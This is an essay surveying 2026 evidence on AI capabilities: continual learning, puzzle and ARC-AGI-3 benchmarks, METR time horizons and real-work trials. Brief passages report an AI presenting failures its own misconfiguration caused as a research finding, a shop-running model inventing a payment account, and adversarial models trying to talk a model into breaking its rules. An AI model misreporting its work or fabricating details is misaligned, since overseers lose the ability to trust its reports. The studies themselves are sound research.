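Writing even a few facts into a model's weights can do a lot of damage. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 20 invented facts in sequence. One fact described a metal that melts when it gets cold. They then asked the model questions that required using the facts, such as whether a container made of the metal could hold liquid nitrogen.

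When training repeated one statement of each fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, it answered 46%. The difference came from the training on later facts, where varied examples protected the earlier facts regardless of how the model had learned them.

After 20 rounds of training on varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of general questions also fell, from 81.0% to 62.3%. The invented facts contradicted what the model already knew, so this may be a harder test than adding ordinary news.

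O'Neill and colleagues examined facts from the repetition runs about which the model could no longer answer any question. The original statements of these facts still had a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. About the same share of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. The model may therefore have lost access to old facts without losing all trace of them, though the experiment didn't show how to recover them.

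Self-distillation limits how far each update moves the model. A student copy of the model learns to match the probabilities a teacher copy assigns to the next token. In some versions, the teacher is the model before the update, which keeps the student closer to its old behaviour. In others, the teacher has the new information in its context window, and training transfers the effect of that information into the student's weights.

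Sparse memory updates change fewer weights. The network has a large table of memory slots. Each token uses only a few of them, and training adjusts only the slots that the new material uses much more than ordinary text does. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then measured its score on older factual questions. For the same amount of new learning, the score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 11% with sparse updates.

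Test-time training adjusts a model's weights while it reads its input, usually by having it predict parts of the text. Many versions discard the changes before the next input. These versions offer another way to process a long text, but continual learning requires the system to keep useful changes.

A model can also write its own training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model restate new information as training examples and choose some of the training settings. They rewarded it for choices that made the updated model perform better. The model is still updated by ordinary training, so self-written data doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

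### Eight methods on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, improve the text in the prompt without changing the weights. Two others compress context, and the other four train the weights on examples or by reinforcement learning. No method did best on every kind of change.

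When the model had to learn tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA learned quickly but also forgot quickly. Its score on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during biology. ACE showed a similar pattern, though less severely. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, was the only method that finished at or above the model's starting score in all three subjects. The compression methods learned little, and their scores stayed fairly flat.

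Self-distillation (SDFT) did much worse when facts changed. The experiment used four monthly copies of Wikipedia and trained the model on about 500 changed facts at each step. SDFT's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pulling the model towards its old answers while training it on new ones seems to have corrupted its knowledge of both the old and the new facts.

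GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts dropped from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours the better answers in a group of attempts, improved on changed facts by an average of 1.6 points. It was the only weight-training method that didn't get better on one set of facts and worse on the other.

GRPO did badly when feedback was noisy. In another test, the model read company reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO and the prompt methods became less accurate on later years, while SDFT's accuracy rose to about 62%. This figure may overstate the model's skill, because a model that usually predicts a rise will do well in a rising market.

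A learner has to know which beliefs to keep and which to replace, and a method that only resists change or only encourages it can't do both. Developers could combine methods, but they would still need a way to decide which one to use for each new piece of information. The study used one small model with its reasoning mode turned off, so a stronger model might make that decision better.

### A model that edits its own weights

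In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model its graded answers to practice maths problems and, instead of training it, let it write code to change its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the sessions that produced the largest gains, the software also tested the finished edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

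The largest model, with 27 billion weights, withdrew its edits in five of the first eight such sessions. The best of the three edits it submitted raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit only increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers reached the 16,384-token limit. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. At least part of the gain therefore came from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematical ability.

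The model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of the copy's weights with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The 27-billion-weight model found the damaged part without reading the original values and brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model.

Three smaller models from the same family failed. The smallest made no edits, and the other two broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights. This fits the claim that the ability appears as models get larger, but the evidence is weak because each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights.

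Every session started from the original weights, so nobody knows whether one edit can build on another. The self-improvement tests covered only mathematics, and they didn't measure whether the model could store a new fact or a skill learned on the job, the main things continual learning is supposed to provide.

### Whether notes make weight changes unnecessary

A model that can keep a million tokens in its context window and look up notes on everything else may never need to change its weights. For facts, the evidence mostly supports this. O'Neill and colleagues' model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt and 46% when it relied on its weights, though the scoring was more lenient for the 91%. A company can also read, correct or delete a note without affecting any other customer.

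Skills are a harder case. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) kept training Qwen3-8B while it handled a stream of 100 conversations. In each one, another model tried to talk it into breaking its rules, and the attacking model adapted its attacks as Qwen3-8B improved. The system stored recent conversations and trained on them repeatedly, a form of replay. With self-distillation, the share of attacks Qwen3-8B resisted rose from 27.2% to 75.2%. With earlier examples in the context window instead, it resisted 24.1%.

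In tests on conversations that the model hadn't yet trained on, the average success rate was 61.2% with self-distillation and 28.3% with examples in context, so the improvement didn't come only from remembering the conversations. But Qwen3-8B may be bad at learning from examples in context, since it did slightly worse with them than with none. A leading model might infer the attackers' tricks from the same examples and write itself a useful warning.

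The weak gains on Asawa and colleagues' benchmark show that models from early 2026 made poor use of their experience, but this result doesn't settle the dispute either, because no system in the comparison changed its weights. Settling it would take an experiment that gives one leading model the same experience in two forms, as notes and as training, and then tests it on new problems of the same kind and on its old abilities. None of the studies above did this.

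Cost could decide between notes and training in some cases. A model has to read its notes every time it uses them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's basic input price of $8 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens of notes add 80 cents to a request, before any discount for reused text. At a thousand requests a day, that is $800 daily. Training doesn't lengthen later requests, but it costs money too, and a company would have to retest the changed model.

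The two approaches can also work together. A system could keep notes for a few months, and its developer could then train the next model on the useful ones. This would avoid constant updates to the weights, and it resembles how companies already train new versions on recent data. It would be a poor substitute for those updates if a job required skills that nobody could put into words, or if customers didn't want their experience to reach a model that everyone uses.

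### What companies have deployed

Keeping weights fixed after deployment still seems to be the norm at the leading AI companies. In July 2026 Tablan and colleagues wrote that developers rarely, if ever, update the weights of the models that agents run on once the system is in use. *Continual Learning Exam* describes products such as Claude Cowork and Codex as learning through stored memories and skills. In November Fan and colleagues still described language models as frozen after training. These accounts can't rule out a private trial at a leading lab.

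Something closer to continual weight training has been used commercially for a narrow task. In September 2025 the maker of the coding tool Cursor said it trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted its suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. All users shared the same model, so it learned what programmers in general wanted rather than the habits of one person or company.

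## Tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems

A model with frozen weights could still solve an unfamiliar problem if it can reason from the information in its context window. Sceptics have long argued that language models can't do this and only recombine solutions from their training text. The evidence on this question comes from puzzles, unpublished games and open problems in mathematics.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

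Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known evidence for the sceptical view, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They gave reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move all the others off it, then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

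The other puzzles were:

- Checker Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks

On each puzzle, accuracy fell as the puzzle grew and was close to zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Around the same size, they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

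Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of this came from the design of the tests. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so the answer for 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were also impossible, because they had six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the researchers marked the models wrong for not solving them. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

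Lawsen was right that some River Crossing cases were impossible, and the Apple researchers dropped them from a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the whole answer takes about 2,550 tokens. The models typically made their first illegal move after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, so they hadn't just stopped to save space. The success with programs is weak evidence too, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably seen the solution many times.

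Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so output length was not a constraint, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it easily solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

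### Why accuracy can collapse suddenly

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a failure of reasoning. They suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long task until one of them changes the output. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is:

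accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If the noise rate r is 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at length 100, 22% at length 200 and 6% at length 400. A graph of these scores would show a collapse even though the noise rate is constant.

They tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt included a simple rule for choosing which disk to move, so the model had no strategy to work out. Accuracy still collapsed along the predicted curve. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula worked once they made the model follow a fixed method. A good fit shows that a sudden collapse can have a gradual cause, but it doesn't prove that attention causes the errors.

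*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy on nine puzzles as the puzzles became more complex, even in newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that accuracy would fall gradually if models really reasoned, so an abrupt fall indicates pattern matching. But LeCun's formula for accumulating errors also predicts an abrupt fall. A model that got each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time would solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. The fall looks abrupt because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and a careful person's accuracy would fall in much the same way.

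The models also failed on different puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at the six lowest difficulty levels, while most of the others started failing at level three. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level four. Uneven training would produce such different results, but a general inability to reason would not.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a flawless run on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without checks, even a system that made only one error per 100,000 moves would have about a 0.003% chance of finishing without a mistake. Checks along the way can therefore make up for a weakness at long exact procedures. Shojaee and colleagues object that tools improve the answer without improving the reasoning, and compare them with software that does a student's integration. Their objection is fair when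 applied to the model's weights, but AGI is a claim about what a system can do, and few people could carry out the 10-disk version's 1,023 moves in their heads either.

### ARC-AGI as a test of a predicted barrier

Puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so they are poor tests of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. François Chollet created ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test that directly. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks are all different, so memorising one doesn't help with the next.

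The benchmark came with a prediction that larger models trained on more text would not solve it. This looked right for five years. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its newest test, the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that searched combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by adjusting a model's weights on the examples in each task. OpenAI's first reasoning models then began to solve the tasks without special preparation, while models that answered without reasoning were still doing badly in March 2026. The prediction about scale was therefore correct, but a new training method enabled models of the same family to solve the tasks.

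ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complicated. People needed about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. By November 2026, the best AI scores were 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the first two people to check ARC-AGI-1's private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Not all of that progress came from reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Developers can have a model invent thousands of similar tasks, solve them and train on the successful attempts, until few tasks of that type are unfamiliar to it. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI tasks number their colours the same way, but the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours.

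### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the earlier grid puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so speed doesn't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. 110 of them are private, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public games.

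ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who got one attempt at each game. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two people completed each one. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. Only 2 of the 14 people who tried one game completed it.

To score a level, ARC Prize takes as its human baseline h the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If a system completes the level in a actions, it scores:

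level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Later levels count for more, with level 5 having five times the weight of level 1. Suppose people typically need 10 actions for each level of a five-level game. A system takes 10 actions on each of the first two levels and 20 on each of the next two, then fails the last. Its level scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is:

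(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%

It completed four of the five levels but earned less than a third of the points. Even perfect play on those four levels would have earned no more than 66.7%. The total score is the average over all the games. A system can therefore score low despite considerable partial success, though the leading models of early 2026 had little such success.

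### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best model score, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of these two models to find out why they scored so low. The models often identified what a control did but not what it was for. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 played one as if it were Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level by luck and carried its mistaken theory into the next. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck on level 2, where it needed to match shapes and push them.

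Scores rose steeply over the summer. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*, with scores on the older grid puzzles for comparison.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
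| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Three companies had nearly perfect scores by November, so a lucky run or a trick known to one laboratory is unlikely to explain them. GPT-5.6 and Inkling 2 Small did well on the grid puzzles but badly on the games, so being good at the puzzles wasn't enough.

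The scoring rules changed during the year, but not by enough to explain the rise. ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median person and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It estimates that this added about half a percentage point. The effect could be larger for a system that completes most levels. If the second-best person took 8 actions and the median person 10, a system that took 10 would have scored 64% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. But the new rule was already in ARC Prize's report of 20 April, more than four months before GPT-6 Astra's result.

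The change of harness made a much bigger difference. At launch the foundation refused to use harnesses for official scores, partly because of an experiment with Opus 4.6. A harness that outside researchers had built around a few public games raised the model's score on a related game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize now reports results with both a minimal standard harness and one that uses the developer's own tools for managing context. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and up to 99.9% with the other, which preserves its hidden reasoning. The near-perfect scores in November must also have come from harnesses that use the developer's tools, because the best standard result was still only 81.2%.

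This harness contains nothing specific to the games, unlike the one that failed to help Opus 4.6 on a new game. It mainly saves the model from having to work things out again. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much it reasoned before each move, and 96.7% with this one, even with reasoning set to "none". Its lower scores with the standard harness were therefore mostly due to a lack of access to its earlier thinking.

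### What the result does and doesn't settle

ARC Prize's staff had expected that an AI might finish a game but would still need far more actions than a person, because it would rely more on trial and error. Instead, with the richer harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so the comparison is with typical successful players. ARC Prize says frontier models now behave in an almost all-or-nothing way, and play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

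The recordings also make blind search an unlikely explanation. Astra kept track of objects and plans with notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

Astra's developers couldn't train it on the private games, but they could have trained it on thousands of invented ones. OpenAI says that its harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't tell us what was in the training data. Such practice would make the result less impressive, though people also come to the test with years of experience, and many have played video games.

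ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" but doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and entirely predictable behavior, whereas the real world is open-ended. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The bet was also about actions, not computation. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

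### New theorems

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of novelty, because nobody can train a model on a solution that doesn't exist. The results of 2026 refuted the expectation in *AGI Systems* that language models would be bad at them. Besides the results on SAT and fluid flow described earlier, GPT-6 Astra helped improve a result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI's proof lowers it to 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

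A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

On 2 December Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Any square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows has a direction that it stretches or rotates without mixing in any other direction. The problem asks whether something similar always holds in infinitely many dimensions. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long, and a formal version has passed computer proof checkers.

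These successes were selected, so they show that AI can find important new theorems but not how often it does. They are also consistent with a narrower sceptical claim in *ARC-AGI-3*, that reasoning models work well only where their training covers the subject thoroughly and a computer can check the answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions, because models are trained on an enormous amount of it and a proof checker can be used to reward every correct step in training. The stronger evidence against the narrower claim comes from the foundation's own games, which require almost no knowledge of any subject.

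### Learning from less data

The strongest remaining objection is that models need far more training data than people do. Someone who took in 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day, which is more than anyone reads or hears, would get through about 1.75 billion words in 20 years, or some 2.2 billion tokens. One trillion tokens is over 400 times as many, and developers train models on several trillion. Critics argue that if people can learn to reason from so little data, models must be learning in a much shallower way.

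Comparing only the amount of text that people and models learn from exaggerates the gap in how efficiently they learn. A person also learns from years of seeing, touching and moving, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages from the same body of text, which no person does. Even a generous allowance for these differences doesn't fully explain the gap. A student can become competent in one subject from a few shelves of books, and nobody has shown that a model could do so from those books alone.

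ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency within a task, which is different from efficiency in training. It starts counting when the player first sees the game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this measure as learning efficiency and expresses the hope that it would allow the first formal comparison between people and AI. The best models have caught up with people by this measure, but they would be far behind if the count started at birth for people and at the first training step for models.

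For most purposes, learning efficiently within a task matters more than learning efficiently in training, because a developer pays for training only once, however many copies of the model it runs. The need for large amounts of training data becomes a barrier to AGI where the data doesn't exist, as with a disease that has affected thirty people or a craft that nobody has written down. A model can still manage in these cases if it learns what it needs during the task, as Astra did with the games. It will struggle if the subject takes months of practice to learn, because it then also needs a way to retain what it learns.

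### What closed problems leave out

All these tests have fixed rules and answers that a computer can check, while real problems often lack both. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out the goal, but they know that there is one, that it is reachable and that the game will show when the level is over. A mathematician who gives a model a famous conjecture has already chosen the question, stated it precisely and established that the answer would matter. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their puzzles, where a simulator can check every step.

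In less clearly defined work, deciding what to work on can be most of the job. A doctor may have to treat a patient before knowing the diagnosis, and a company that launches one product never finds out how the alternative would have sold. The situation can also change while someone is thinking, and other people may have reasons to mislead them. Perfect scores on games and proofs are weak evidence that an AI system can handle these difficulties, and long pieces of real work test this better.

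## AI systems in extended real work and in AI research

In most jobs, it doesn't matter how the worker remembers things. An AI system can keep notes, search old files and run programs, so a weakness in its memory or reasoning is a barrier to useful work only if the work still goes wrong even with these aids.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Kwa and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works.

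The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Each task must be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another fault, can be one long task.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

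P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a three-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore three hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals are also new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might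 finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

Time horizons have grown faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

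METR published a new version, with longer and more open-ended tasks, on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would mean a doubling every four months, which roughly agrees with that rate.

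Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to forecasts. In 2025 UK AISI cited a doubling time of seven months, which implied that models would complete month-long tasks by 2030. With a starting point of 40 hours in September 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would complete month-long tasks around April 2027.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

The long end of the scale has always had few tasks. In January 2026 METR had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, of which only five had measured human times and the rest had estimates. In March METR counted about 230 tasks in all, none longer than 30 hours, and said the choice of tasks often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction.

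The uncertainty was greater for the strongest models because they passed nearly every task. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress if time horizons double every four months. The new task suite should narrow such intervals, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates too.

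The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the older analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that doubles every model's horizon raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also stronger workers, because their times would make those tasks look too short. METR hadn't released the data needed to check this.

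Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model's time horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, took much more. Crossing this flat stretch may explain part of the early exponential growth in time horizons, but not the growth in 2026, when the leading models were already well past it.

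### From test tasks to real jobs

METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. The November update adds tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. On evaluation design, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", an improvement on the models of a year earlier, which were "clearly below the bar".

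OpenAI reported a similar gap that month, according to Newsroom America. Its models did worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's models achieved on internal work and 41 times as long as Google's did. He also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

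Those 12 minutes aren't comparable to METR's working week, which is a 50% horizon. Naam also reconstructed his benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability, so they aren't METR measurements. Some of the tasks people assign may also be impossible, as Naam discusses. Suppose nobody could meet 15% of the requests, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model would then need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. For the model in the example above, with a 12-hour horizon, that would cut the 80% horizon from three hours to 45 minutes. Impossible tasks could account for part of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

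Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

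The mistakes are more informative than the average. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. Neither failure seems to come from a lack of memory or tools. Astra had enough information to see that its own setting had caused the problem.

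In a November follow-up for Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra along with four other models, and again none met the standard. But Epoch had removed one task, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready.

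### Freelance projects and a shop

The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as design and data analysis, to measure whether a client would accept an AI's work in place of a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, according to figures quoted in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article. Those scores date from 2025 and are weak evidence about models several generations newer. According to the same comment, 45.6% of the failed projects were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. These categories describe the work the agent produced but don't identify why it failed. For example, an agent might leave a video half-finished because it forgot part of the brief, couldn't operate the editing software or wrongly judged the video complete.

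Anthropic's Project Vend put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in the company's office. In the first trial, in spring 2025, the shop made no profit. The model sold metal cubes below cost, invented a payment account and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. UK AISI cites Project Vend and AI Village, where teams of agents take on challenges such as raising money for charity, as evidence that AI systems struggle in messy settings.

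Several weaknesses contributed. The model showed bad judgement in giving in to customers, and Anthropic suspected that training it to be helpful had encouraged this. It also had trouble with memory, or at least learning, since it once announced an end to discounts and resumed them within days. Anthropic thought that better instructions and business software would have prevented many of the mistakes. In a second trial later in 2025, Anthropic gave newer models a customer database and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks mostly stopped. The improvement fits the idea that ordinary engineering can fix many of these problems, but the model and the harness changed together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

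Nobody traced a failure in these tests to context window length or energy cost. When anyone identified a cause, it was most often poor judgement, such as misreading a result, choosing a poor design or trusting the wrong person. There is no such breakdown of the gap at OpenAI and Google, so limited memory could still account for much of it. An employee's request often depends on what was said in earlier meetings, which a model can't use if nobody wrote it down.

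### Three studies of AI doing AI research

A barrier that needs a new idea matters less if AI can find that idea. Three studies from 2026 tested AI systems on different parts of a researcher's job, and their results at first seem to conflict.

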